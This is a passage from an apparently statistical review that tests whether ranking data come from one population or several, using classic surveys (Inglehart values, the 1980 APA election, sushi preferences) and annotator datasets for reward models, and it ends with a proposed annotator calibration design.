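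We can use Croon's published scores to test whether his model masked a group. If it did, the five orders in TCA's mixed group should be more common than his three classes predict.

| Answers | Predicted by Croon's three classes | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A and C on top (Inglehart's materialists) | 1,192 | 1,188 |
| B and D on top (Inglehart's postmaterialists) | 164 | 173 |
| One of each on top (Inglehart's mixed class) | 905 | 901 |
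| The five orders in TCA's mixed group | 184 | 173 |
| D, A, C, B (TCA's outlier) | 30 | 30 |

The model has no mixed class, yet it predicts almost exactly the observed number of mixed answers. Someone who cares mainly about order and has no strong view on the other goals will often put free speech or democracy second. According to the model, about half of the people in TCA's mixed group fit this description, and most of the rest belong to the postmaterialist class.

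Croon's model does not fit perfectly. Over all 24 orders, the chi-squared statistic is about 23 on 12 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.03). But the largest misfit is for the order A, B, D, C, which 29 people gave, while the model predicted 46. That order belongs to TCA's mixed group, so if the model had masked the group, more people should have given that order than the model predicted.

Inglehart's classes are not an independent check, because his rule assigns them from the same rankings. The classes depend only on each person's top two choices, and TCA detects no mixed group in those choices alone. Respondents' ages would be a better test, since the theory predicts that postmaterialists are younger, but a table of rankings doesn't include ages.

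All three statistical methods find a group of 20–23% that gives order a low priority. Order has the lowest score in Croon's third class and comes last in the central ranking of Lee and Yu's third group, where last place has the largest of the four weights. The methods group everyone else differently. The two mixtures divide them by whether they put prices or order first, while TCA keeps most of them together and separates a small group that cares little about prices.

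### The American Psychological Association election

In 1980, the American Psychological Association (APA) elected candidate C as president from a field of five. A and C were research psychologists, D and E were clinical psychologists, and B was a community psychologist. Voters could rank as many candidates as they liked, and 5,738 of the 15,449 ballots ranked all five.

*A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data* (Diaconis, 1989) is the best-known analysis of the complete ballots. According to Choulakian and Allard's summary, Diaconis described the APA as divided into academics and clinicians who were on uneasy terms. Voters seemed to choose a side first and then a candidate within it, with candidate B in the middle, perhaps closer to the clinicians. The candidates' professions provide a check from outside the ballots. The voters' own professions would be a stronger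 check, but the ballots do not record them.

Counting which candidates took the top two places on each ballot supports Diaconis without any fitted model. The two research psychologists (A and C) took both places on 1,233 ballots, and the two clinicians (D and E) did so on 834. Random ranking would give each pair about 574, and the other eight pairs averaged 459. These counts are hard to reconcile with a single population, because if all voters had shared one consensus that began with A and C, D and E would seldom have taken the top two places together.

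Choulakian and Allard's version of TCA finds the same two camps and some smaller groups. This procedure also divides random rankings into groups. As a baseline, the last column below gives the share of the 120 possible orders that fall into each group, which is the size the group would have if everybody ranked at random.

| TCA group | Favoured candidates | Share of ballots | Share if ballots were random |
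|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A, C | 31.0% | 20.0% |
| Clinical | D, E | 23.7% | 20.0% |
| Mixed | A, B, D | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Mixed | B, C, E | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| Noisy group | – | 19.1% | 26.7% |

The research group is well above its baseline, and the clinical group is somewhat above its own. Both mixed groups are smaller than random ballots would make them, so nothing suggests that they are separate populations. Choulakian and Allard also consider only the research and clinical groups meaningful, but they based that view on their knowledge of the candidates.

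Because of this baseline, the 31.0% and 23.7% could also greatly overstate how many voters were committed to each group's view. Suppose about 16% of voters firmly backed the researchers, 9% firmly backed the clinicians, and the other three-quarters ranked at random. The procedure would then produce groups of roughly 31%, 24%, 13% and 13%, with 20% left over, close to the real result. Voters were surely not that indifferent, but the example shows how large the overstatement can be.

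Murphy and Martin (2003), in *Mixtures of distance-based models for ranking data*, fitted Mallows mixtures to the same ballots. They got the best results with the Cayley distance, which is the minimum number of swaps of two candidates needed to turn one ranking into another. BIC selected five components, while ICL selected only one.

Choulakian and Allard reproduce the central orders of the five components. Oddly, none begins with both researchers or both clinicians, although 36% of ballots did. The orders make more sense if each printed string lists the positions of candidates A to E, with A standing for first place, B for second and so on. "B, D, A, E, C" would then mean that candidate A came second, B fourth, C first, D fifth and E third.

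| Share | Order as printed | Order if the letters are positions |
|---|---|---|
| About 42% | D, B, E, C, A | E, B, D, A, C |
| 31% | C, D, E, A, B | D, E, A, B, C |
| 12% | B, C, A, D, E | C, A, B, D, E |
| 8% | B, C, A, E, D | C, A, B, E, D |
| 7% | B, D, A, E, C | C, A, E, B, D |

This reading is an inference, but the last row supports it, because 162 voters gave the order C, A, E, B, D, compared with about 48 expected if voters ranked at random. If it is right, the five components are two clinical groups and three research groups that differ mainly in where they place the other side's candidates. The five components selected using BIC would then be subdivisions of Diaconis's two camps, consistent with his analysis.

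The shares still don't measure the sizes of the camps. The 42% component has a precision of only 0.10, so each swap of two candidates away from its central order lowers a ballot's probability by 10%. The central order itself has a probability of 1.1%, compared with 0.8% under random ranking. The component therefore describes voters who hardly agree on an order, whichever way we read the letters.

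The near-random component is diffuse enough to overlap with all the others, so nobody can say with confidence whether a given ballot came from it or from a research group. ICL penalizes such unclear memberships, which probably explains why it selects a single component. That component is also very diffuse, with a probability of about 1.6% for its central order, so a developer would be wrong to report it as proof of a consensus.

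Other criteria select different numbers of groups. *Angle-Based Models for Ranking Data* (2017) describes a mixture model based on the angle between rankings. The deviance information criterion, another score that penalises complexity, selected three groups for the complete ballots, the same number the paper reports from earlier work.

*Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) included the incomplete ballots and compared fits with one to twelve components. Five components had the best BIC, but that model failed both goodness-of-fit checks, with p-values below 0.0001. The paper recommends fitting ballots of different lengths separately. Ballots that name only one candidate cannot reveal groups, because they provide only five vote totals, one per candidate.

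A single central order can completely hide the division among voters. *Mallows Ranking Models* (2018) reports a fit with one central order for all 15,449 ballots, which is C, A, E, D, B. This order looks like a mild preference for researchers over clinicians, although many voters preferred the clinicians.

### Sushi preferences

In the sushi survey, 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. No order occurs more than three times, so counting whole rankings is useless. Choulakian and Allard found four groups and classed the remaining 12.4% as noise.

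| Share | Tastes of the group |
|---|---|
| 48.4% | Fatty tuna, sea urchin and salmon roe at the top; squid, egg and cucumber roll at the bottom |
| 19.1% | Fatty tuna, sea eel and shrimp at the top; salmon roe and sea urchin at the bottom |
| 13.2% | All three kinds of tuna near the top |
| 6.9% | Squid, sea urchin, salmon roe and shrimp at the top; all three kinds of tuna low |

The largest group contains 48.4% of people, far more than the 12.9% expected from random rankings. People belong to it if they give at most 12 Borda points in total to four items: cucumber roll, egg, squid and tuna roll. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten scores go to these items, and 27 of them (12.9%) add up to 12 or less.

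The fourth group is the most doubtful. Up to 17.6% of random rankings would meet its condition, though earlier rounds would remove some of them, so a group of 6.9% is weak evidence of a distinct taste.

The division over sea urchin is easier to believe because it appears even inside the largest group. In the cluster closest to that group's edge, 68 of the 401 people ranked sea urchin first, 52 ranked it last and only 19 ranked it third from last. Most people in the cluster placed shrimp somewhere in the middle. Noise around one consensus would normally concentrate an item's rankings near one position, not at both ends.

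Mixture models support the main preference order but not the share of people who hold it. Choulakian and Allard cite a published mixture whose largest component has almost the same order as their own largest group, but that component contains 27.6% of people, while their group contains 48.4%. The published mixture has no separate group for outliers. The fit by Sørensen and colleagues, described earlier, has five groups.

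These comparisons all use the same rankings. Choulakian and Allard call sea urchin and salmon roe "daring". That label makes the 19.1% group easy to picture, but they do not check whether the group's members avoid unusual food in general.

### Small samples

In 1968, 39 psychologists at the University of Nijmegen ranked the nine areas of their department for a study by Roskam. Choulakian's taxicab correspondence analysis split them into groups of 23 and 16. The larger group put mathematical and experimental psychology first and cultural psychology last. The smaller group preferred educational, clinical and social psychology and put physiological psychology last.

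This split has some independent support. Jan de Leeuw had analysed the same rankings in 2006 with nonlinear principal components, a method that places similar people close together on a map. He found a fairly clear line between quantitative and qualitative areas, and psychologists from the same area were generally near one another. The psychologists' areas are outside information, which the sushi groups lack, but Choulakian does not report how many members of each area fell into each of his groups.

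A later analysis by de Leeuw and Patrick Mair described physiological psychology as somewhat separate from the other areas. Choulakian disagrees, because physiological psychology ranks near the middle in his larger group and last only in the smaller one. A map of the whole pool can make an item look unusual when only one group dislikes it.

With 39 people, the group sizes are very uncertain. Even if we knew which group each person belonged to, 23 out of 39 would be compatible with a true share from about 44% to 74%, so the survey cannot show which group was the majority among psychologists in general.

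Choulakian also analysed a 1978 survey in which 82 Belgian students ranked 16 combinations of sons and daughters, from no children to three of each. His procedure divided them into groups of 68 and 14. The larger group liked two of each best and no children least, while the smaller group liked one of each best and three of each least. People's ideal family size can vary gradually, so the two groups may be two ends of one range. The smaller group has the higher global homogeneity coefficient (80.4% against 75.3%), but a high coefficient does not show a gap between the groups.

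### Which findings depend on the method

Across these surveys, the methods give the most consistent results about which items people disagree on. Different models and simple counts all show the low priority that some Germans gave to order and the opposition between research and clinical psychologists. The sushi survey's main taste also appears in more than one analysis.

The number of groups and their sizes depend much more on the method, largely because the methods treat people without clear preferences differently. TCA assigns many of them to the camp they happen to resemble, a Mallows mixture can give them a diffuse component of their own, and ICL may put everyone in one group when that component overlaps with the rest. As a result, mixtures fitted to the same 5,738 APA ballots have one, three or five groups, even though voters' top two choices clearly show the division between the candidates.

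## What data from annotators of model responses show

Unlike respondents to the classic surveys, annotators of model responses mostly judge different prompts from one another, so statisticians often cannot use the same methods on their labels. What we can learn about subgroups depends first on what the developers recorded.

### What three datasets record

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared three public datasets, including Community Alignment, which they collected at Meta.

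| | Anthropic's HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Labels linked to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Imai and colleagues give an older count of 3,196 annotators for Community Alignment.

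The crowd workers who labelled Anthropic's HH dataset made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, enough to learn a good deal about every one of them. But Anthropic released the labels without annotator identities, so the data can't show whether the annotators fall into groups with different preferences or just label noisily. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compared HH labels with explicit principles for good responses and found that annotators often exercised their judgement arbitrarily. The released data don't show whether a few annotators did this all the time or all of them did it occasionally.

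PRISM links each label to a person and a profile. Annotators in 75 countries gave details such as their age and education, and described their values in their own words. One retired man whose profile *PRISM-X* (2026) reproduces wrote that people are stronger when united, which reveals little about whether he likes long answers. *Drift* (2025) makes the more general point that people's stated values may not have guided their labels. PRISM annotators scored responses from 1 to 100, so we can recover a ranking of each set, but they wrote their own prompts. Two annotators may therefore seem to have different tastes because they asked about different things.

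In Community Alignment, many people judged the same responses to the same opening prompt, and each person's labels are linked across prompts. But annotators only picked the best of four responses. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out, this leaves the order of the other three unknown, so we cannot calculate Borda scores. First choices still provide some of the evidence, as the two example pools showed.

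Some results reported for PRISM come from simulated users instead of its annotators. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate the 1,500 users and make their choices, so any groups in such data are groups among GPT-4o's simulated users.

### Disagreement over the same two responses

The best evidence on why annotators disagree comes from two other datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five). Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for both in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had strong preferences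 in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted what could have caused each disagreement. A pair could have several causes. These were the most common:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
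| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not noise. I would put it more weakly, because they inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators. For example, when one response is long and the other short, annotators may have chosen for a reason other than length, or by chance.

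Noise alone could produce the 39% rate of disagreement. Leaving ties aside, if four people each pick a shared favourite 88% of the time, at least one will disagree with the others on 39% of pairs. Such people would contradict themselves on about 21% of repeated questions, less than the 32% found for the ten people in the three-day retest described at the start.

The reward models are better evidence against simple noise. If all annotators shared the same scores and differed only through Bradley–Terry noise, they should disagree most often on pairs with close scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether small score gaps identified the strongly diverging pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. Their Bradley–Terry models, trained on majority labels, scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, so strong disagreement was no more common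 among pairs with small gaps. This fits conflicting tastes better than noise around shared scores, although the comparison also included pairs annotators had called ties, which should have small gaps too. The models also predicted only about two-thirds of labels correctly, so their score gaps are rough estimates.

Models that predicted a range of scores for each response reached 0.62 and 0.65. Their only input was the text, so some of the disagreement must depend on the prompt and responses. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. In one response, the model described itself as a server, while in the other it displayed a command line and waited for input. Annotators could reasonably prefer either response, and those who chose the same one might not share any other preferences.

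Zhang, Wang and colleagues classified pairs of responses, not the annotators. Their results make pure noise a less plausible explanation for disagreement between annotators, but they don't show whether the same annotators consistently prefer short answers.

### Value scores in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. For most prompts, two responses represented opposite values, such as traditional and secular, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. The researchers scored the two opposing responses 0 and 1 and the balanced response 0.5, left out choices of the default answer, and averaged each person's scores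 on two dimensions of value.

In every country, scores varied widely and each of the four combinations of values had a substantial share of people. If nationality were the main dividing line, we would expect most people in a country to be on the same side. The overall distribution had a single peak near the balanced position. Taken at face value, these results show gradual variation within countries rather than national camps.

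The scores are too noisy, though, to show whether the annotators form one population or several. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions, so each score averages roughly seven choices. If all 15,000 people had identical leanings, choosing each pole 30% of the time and the balanced response 40% of the time, 22% of them would still score below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a dimension by chance. The spread is therefore weaker evidence of lasting differences than it looks. The single peak is also weak evidence against separate groups, because noise would blur two equal groups with true averages of 0.35 and 0.65 into roughly one peak.

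The survey does show how annotators with different values can produce labels that agree. The researchers wrote responses that differed in values, but developers usually sample responses from language models. In English, the 21 models tested overwhelmingly gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression. When a model generated four responses independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Religious and secular annotators could agree perfectly about a set without a traditional response, because it lacks the answer they would disagree about. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and Community Alignment used this method for its opening prompts. Its annotators may therefore disagree more than HH's even if both groups have the same tastes.

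### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question the assumption in all these studies that a label is a sign of what somebody prefers. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. The paper distinguishes these two kinds of answer from genuine preferences and from measurement errors, such as misreading the task.

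The researchers measured inconsistency by looking for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. They used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings, and counted a person's two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

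| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56% | 37% |
| Average difference between scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by almost 60 points on average for the overall mean to be 23.7. But the 44 of those that the researchers examined most closely differed by only 35 points. The figures may come from different sets of pairs, so I would not rely on the 56% figure.

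In those 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers attributed 25 to the absence of any opinion, 14 to preferences built on the spot, 4 to measurement errors and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive.

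All 44 cases entered the analysis because their scores differed, so they cannot be used to estimate how many PRISM labels do not reflect an opinion. Some of these scores may reflect real opinions, because PRISM annotators scored each response alongside competing ones, from least to most preferred, and a greeting may deserve a lower score next to a better greeting.

PluriHarms avoids that problem because its annotators rated each prompt separately. The clearest test used three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing. Scores within a pair differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Three pairs are a limited basis for estimating a general rate, but changes in the alternatives being compared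 cannot explain the large differences found here.

### How unstable answers imitate or hide a subgroup

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

A developer could easily mistake the less consistent half for a subgroup with permissive values. Suppose everybody believes that a prompt deserves a 90, but some people answer at random half the time. Their random answers average 50, so their overall average is 70, and they look 20 points more lenient than careful annotators who hold the same view. The scale can also make strict annotators more consistent, because somebody who gives nearly every prompt 100 has little room to vary.

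Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict inconsistency from annotators' demographics, ideology or psychological traits, so there was no obvious group to screen out. If some of the lenient annotators really do have permissive values, filtering by consistency alone could make the pool more uniform by excluding one side of a real disagreement.

Unstable answers can also make a division among annotators hard to detect. If two equal camps had opposite tastes, but members followed their own camp's taste only 60% of the time, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree on 50% of pairs. One annotator labeling each pair twice would give different answers on 48%. Repeat labels could in principle reveal the camps, but only by detecting this difference of two percentage points.

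Repeat labels would make subgroups look more real than they are when annotators interpret the instructions differently. Some annotators may always read "helpful" as "informative" and others as "emotionally supportive". Both groups will repeat their answers consistently, and a mixture model will separate them, but clearer instructions might end the disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that no consistency check can detect this problem, and suggest interviewing annotators or testing whether the same question works differently in different groups.

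### Raters who use the scale differently

Some differences between annotators are lasting without being differences in taste. In *PEBS*, Arnav Raj studied 1,394 PRISM annotators with at least six scores each. He started from a reward model trained on everyone and fitted a line for each person:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_j \times \text{reward} + \beta_j + \text{noise}.$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is high for a generous rater, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is high for someone who spreads scores widely. When the method pulls these estimates towards the average of all raters, the weight on the person's own estimate is

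$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the true variance between people and $V_j$ is the uncertainty of the individual estimate. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose true offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and single scores have a noise of 23. If someone scores 20 points above expectation over six responses, the weight is 0.53 and the method adjusts that person's offset by about 11 points. After 50 responses, the adjustment would be 18.

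Fitting one line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points in predicting a person's held-out scores. Partial pooling reduced that error by 8.6%, to 23.3 points, and fitting separate lines without pooling reduced it by 7.0%. When Raj fitted the lines to earlier scores and tested them on later ones, partial pooling still reduced the error by 7.6%, which is good evidence that the differences between raters persist. Partial pooling improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for 28.1%. It needs about five scores per person before it beats the common line.

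Most of the gain came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. Accuracy in predicting which of two responses a person preferred was 68.3% with or without the individual lines, as expected, because a line with a positive slope doesn't change the order of a person's scores. Generous and harsh raters can rank responses identically, so a clustering algorithm applied to raw scores could find "generous" and "harsh" groups in a pool with one consensus ranking. Converting each person's scores to a ranking before clustering removes these differences.

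The slopes give a rough test for opposed camps. In the divided pool, the 48 people in the smaller camp would have negative slopes, since they dislike what the reward model scores highly. Only one of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a negative slope after partial pooling. This is evidence against a large group that opposes the majority on every issue, but much weaker evidence against groups that differ on a few issues. People with conflicting values can still agree that some responses are bad, such as the PRISM responses that just repeated the prompt.

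Demographics explained almost none of the differences. Of six traits, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically significant effect, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance in offsets. This is discouraging for tests that compare recorded groups and for models such as the one proposed in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025). In that model, everyone shares one reward but follows it more or less reliably depending on context such as age or gender.

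Imai and colleagues compared whole datasets by estimating how much the strength of preferences varied in each. The estimates were generally lowest for HH, higher for PRISM and highest for Community Alignment. They treat HH as a relatively homogeneous control, but it combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues detected this mixture. The model Imai and colleagues used had no annotator identities and allowed only positive strengths, so a low estimate cannot establish that annotators agree.

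### Clusters and mixtures fitted to preference data

No published study appears to have tested real annotators' rankings of model responses for homogeneity, or fitted a mixture of Mallows or Plackett–Luce models to them. The nearest attempts differ from this in important ways.

The clustering of 21 workers described earlier used data from real people, but its predictions were too close to chance to show whether the workers formed distinct groups.

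In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted Plackett–Luce mixtures to two preference datasets. In UltraFeedback, the "groups" were four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, by which a language model had rated responses. In PERSONA, they were 12 simulated user profiles. The researchers set the number of components to four and 12 in advance and kept only UltraFeedback prompts on which the criteria gave different rankings. Their method put 70.9% of rankings in the correct group for UltraFeedback and 57.1% for PERSONA, compared with about 27% and 19% for three mixtures of Bradley–Terry models.

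The paper explains that short rankings make it hard to identify groups of annotators because different groups can produce the same results. Suppose half the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only three of the four, the results look the same as if the groups' orders were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. To get longer rankings, the researchers generated extra responses and placed them all below the ones in the dataset. This improved the results, but the researchers assumed the extra positions instead of asking annotators to judge them. The theorem that longer rankings identify the groups requires data on how often people would prefer the generated responses, which the method doesn't collect.

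Shen and colleagues trained their mixture of reward models on preference-700K as well, a collection of pairs from many sources. They again fixed the number of components beforehand, and the training penalised any solution in which one component dominated. The method may be useful for personalisation, but because it works against a one-group answer, its components are not evidence that the pool contains several groups.

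### Separate groups, gradual differences or particular prompts

The case for separate groups among real annotators is currently the weakest. The best evidence for it is the 11–15% of pairs on which people had strong and opposite preferences. Disputes over refusals are a plausible place to look for groups, since someone who wants a model to refuse one borderline request may want it to refuse others. To show that such groups exist, researchers would have to find the same people on the same side across many prompts, and the studies above did not test for this pattern.

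Gradual differences among raters have more direct support. Raters' habits persisted from earlier scores to later ones, and the value scores in the five-country survey had one peak. But partial pooling treats all raters as draws from one distribution, so its success cannot rule out separate groups. The persistent habits also mostly concern how raters use the scale. I think tastes for length or formality probably vary gradually too, though this evidence does not establish it.

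There is also good evidence that some disagreement is tied to particular prompts. About a fifth of the diverging pairs involved an unclear task, and models could partly predict disagreement from the text. Such disagreement doesn't fit neatly into the usual distinction between one population and several. Annotators might split 60–40 on every prompt, with different people in the minority each time. They would then form no lasting groups, but a reward model would still learn a compromise on each prompt.

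A researcher could begin to separate these explanations by checking whether people who agree on one prompt also tend to agree on others. Community Alignment already has the data for this check in its linked labels and 2,582 shared prompts.

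## How to run the check on reward-model data

Community Alignment is unusual in having shared prompts. The classic methods need many rankings of the same items, but most reward-model datasets have only a few labels per prompt, often for a single pair of responses and without annotator identifiers.

Liu, Shi and Sun also note that classic ranking models estimate one score for each item in a fixed list, while a reward model has to score any response to any prompt. A Mallows model of InstructGPT's data would need a separate central ranking for every prompt, usually estimated from only one person's ranking.

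Choosing pairs more efficiently does not by itself show whether annotators come from one population or several. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) describes random pairs and a Bradley–Terry model as the default practice, and simulates ways to learn more from each label. For 100 items, Borda scores based on every possible pair took 4,950 comparisons, about nine times as many as most of the other methods used. The most efficient method chooses new pairs based on earlier answers. But the simulation gives each item one true value for all annotators, so it assumes a homogeneous pool.

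### A shared calibration set

This procedure combines steps that researchers have tested separately. It starts with a calibration set, a small collection of prompts and responses that every annotator ranks alongside their ordinary work.

Suppose 120 annotators each rank four responses to each of 40 prompts. They rank ten of the prompts again a week later, and two extra prompts each include a pair of identical responses to catch people who are not reading. Each person gives 52 rankings, which at three minutes each takes 2.6 hours per person and about 310 hours in total.

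Having every annotator judge every item has a precedent in DICES-350, a chatbot safety dataset in which the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used it to simulate comparisons between two AI models. With 5,000 ratings, one comparison had a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation, but 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. Ignoring who gave each rating had overstated the evidence. Some measures also needed 100 raters per conversation instead of 40 when the simulation tracked raters. A homogeneity check faces the same problem, so it needs persistent annotator identifiers and many people per prompt.

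Several choices in the design affect what the data can show:

- **Prompts.** Half should be a random sample of ordinary training prompts, and half should invite familiar disputes, such as when to refuse or how much detail to give. Only the random half can show how common a division is in ordinary data.
- **Four responses.** Rankings of three can leave two Plackett–Luce groups unidentifiable, as the theorems described earlier show.
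- **Rankings instead of scores.** In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), the estimated reliability of a single rater fell to zero on most criteria because some raters were harsher than others. The raters still agreed on the relative order of the dialogues.
- **Ties.** Suppose 40% of annotators prefer the second response, and the other 60% have no preference but always pick the first when the form forces a choice. The labels will split 60–40 in favour of a response that nobody prefers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if we do not know how people settle ties, forced choices cannot identify even the average preference.
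- **Delayed repeats in a new order.** Reversing the order on the second showing exposes people who favour a position on the screen. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used such repeats in a study of how similar pairs of responses are. Annotators agreed only weakly with one another about overall similarity (Krippendorff's α of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement), but every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale.

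Developers should keep weak preferences in the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only "much better" choices to test models because people repeated "slightly better" choices too inconsistently. That makes sense for a test set, but excluding weak preferences from a homogeneity check would make groups of annotators look more firmly divided than they are.

### Disagreement within and between annotators

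The analyst starts with the ten repeated prompts because measuring persistent disagreement, $\tau$, requires no model of groups. For one pair of responses per prompt, the analyst computes $\tau$ by multiplying answers within and between annotators, as described earlier, counting ties as 0.

Suppose there are no ties, the pairs split 60–40, and annotators contradict themselves 34% of the time. The average product is then 0.32 within annotators and 0.04 between them, so $\tau = 0.28$. Differences in reliability alone can produce a $\tau$ of at most 0.16, so some annotators must persistently favour the minority response. Two camps, with 68% and 32% of the annotators, would give these figures if members followed their own camp's taste 78% of the time.

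The number of people per prompt also matters. Estimating the between-annotator product by multiplying different people's answers avoids the bias that comes from squaring the average answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that squaring the average makes $\tau$ too small by $(1-\mu^2)/n$ on average, where $n$ is the number of forced-choice labels. For a 60–40 split, the error is only 0.008 with 120 labels but 0.24 with four.

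### Is the label budget large enough?

Saravanan and colleagues also give sample sizes that guarantee a correct decision on every question from their rule for responding to disagreement. The rule compares $\tau$ and the share of hidden ties with thresholds. For $Q$ questions and an allowed error probability $\delta$, these amounts per question are sufficient:

$$n_R \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_B \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_A \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}.$$

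$n_R$ is the number of pairs of repeat labels, $n_B$ is the number of anonymous forced choices, and $n_A$ is the number of labels from a form that allows "no preference". The margin $\Gamma$ is the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold.

For 20 questions, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 7.78. Each question needs about 24,900 repeat pairs, 99,600 forced choices and 1,560 labels with the extra option. The total for all 20 questions is about three million labels.

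A developer doesn't need to collect that many for a first check. The formulas give worst-case guarantees that assume only that each answer lies within fixed limits, and they require all 20 decisions to be right at once. In the paper's simulations, the rule worked reliably with 512 forced choices and at most 64 labels or pairs of every other kind per question, though the margin was 0.13, which is slightly easier than 0.1.

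Pooling across questions reduces the data needed by much more, because a check for subgroups can begin with the average $\tau$. Ten repeated prompts and 120 annotators give 1,200 repeat pairs. For the example above, the exact variance formulas give a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.06 for the average if all answers are independent. If people differ enough in consistency to create a correlation of 0.1 between one person's repeat pairs, the margin grows to about ±0.08. An estimate of 0.28 would still be clearly above 0.16.

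Averaging over prompts reduces the number of labels needed, but the average doesn't show which prompts annotators disagree on. It could hide a strong disagreement on one prompt in ten. To analyze each prompt separately, a developer needs far more labels per prompt.

### Linking groups across prompts

Annotators form a group only if the same people agree with each other across different prompts, so persistent disagreement on single prompts is not enough to establish one. A statistician can model this consistency across prompts in three ways.

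| Link | What it assumes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One type per annotator | Each person's type stays the same on all prompts, and answers are independent once we know the type | Many people on the same prompts |
| Response features | Known features, such as length, explain the division and have the same effect on every prompt | Annotator identifiers, but not shared prompts |
| A mixture of reward functions | A few reward models describe everyone and generalise to new prompts | Many labels per annotator |

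The type model makes the weakest assumption about tastes, because each type can have a different central ranking for every prompt. Using it requires no theory of why people who want short answers might also want fewer refusals. But it cannot predict how each type would rank responses to a new prompt, and its number of parameters grows quickly. With Plackett–Luce rankings of four responses, a two-type model has 121 parameters for 20 prompts.

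Features let the analyst use ordinary training data. One model that Liu, Shi and Sun describe combines information about the annotator, $v$, with features of the response, $\phi$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(v^\top\Theta\,[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)]\big).$$

The matrix $\Theta$ contains the weight that each kind of annotator gives each feature. If $\phi$ comes from a language model, it may have 4,096 dimensions, so the statistical model treats the whole matrix as generated by a few underlying patterns. A short list of named features is easier to check, but it misses disagreements over features that aren't on the list. Features that occur together can also be misleading. For example, annotators who seem to prefer longer answers may actually prefer the extra facts in them.

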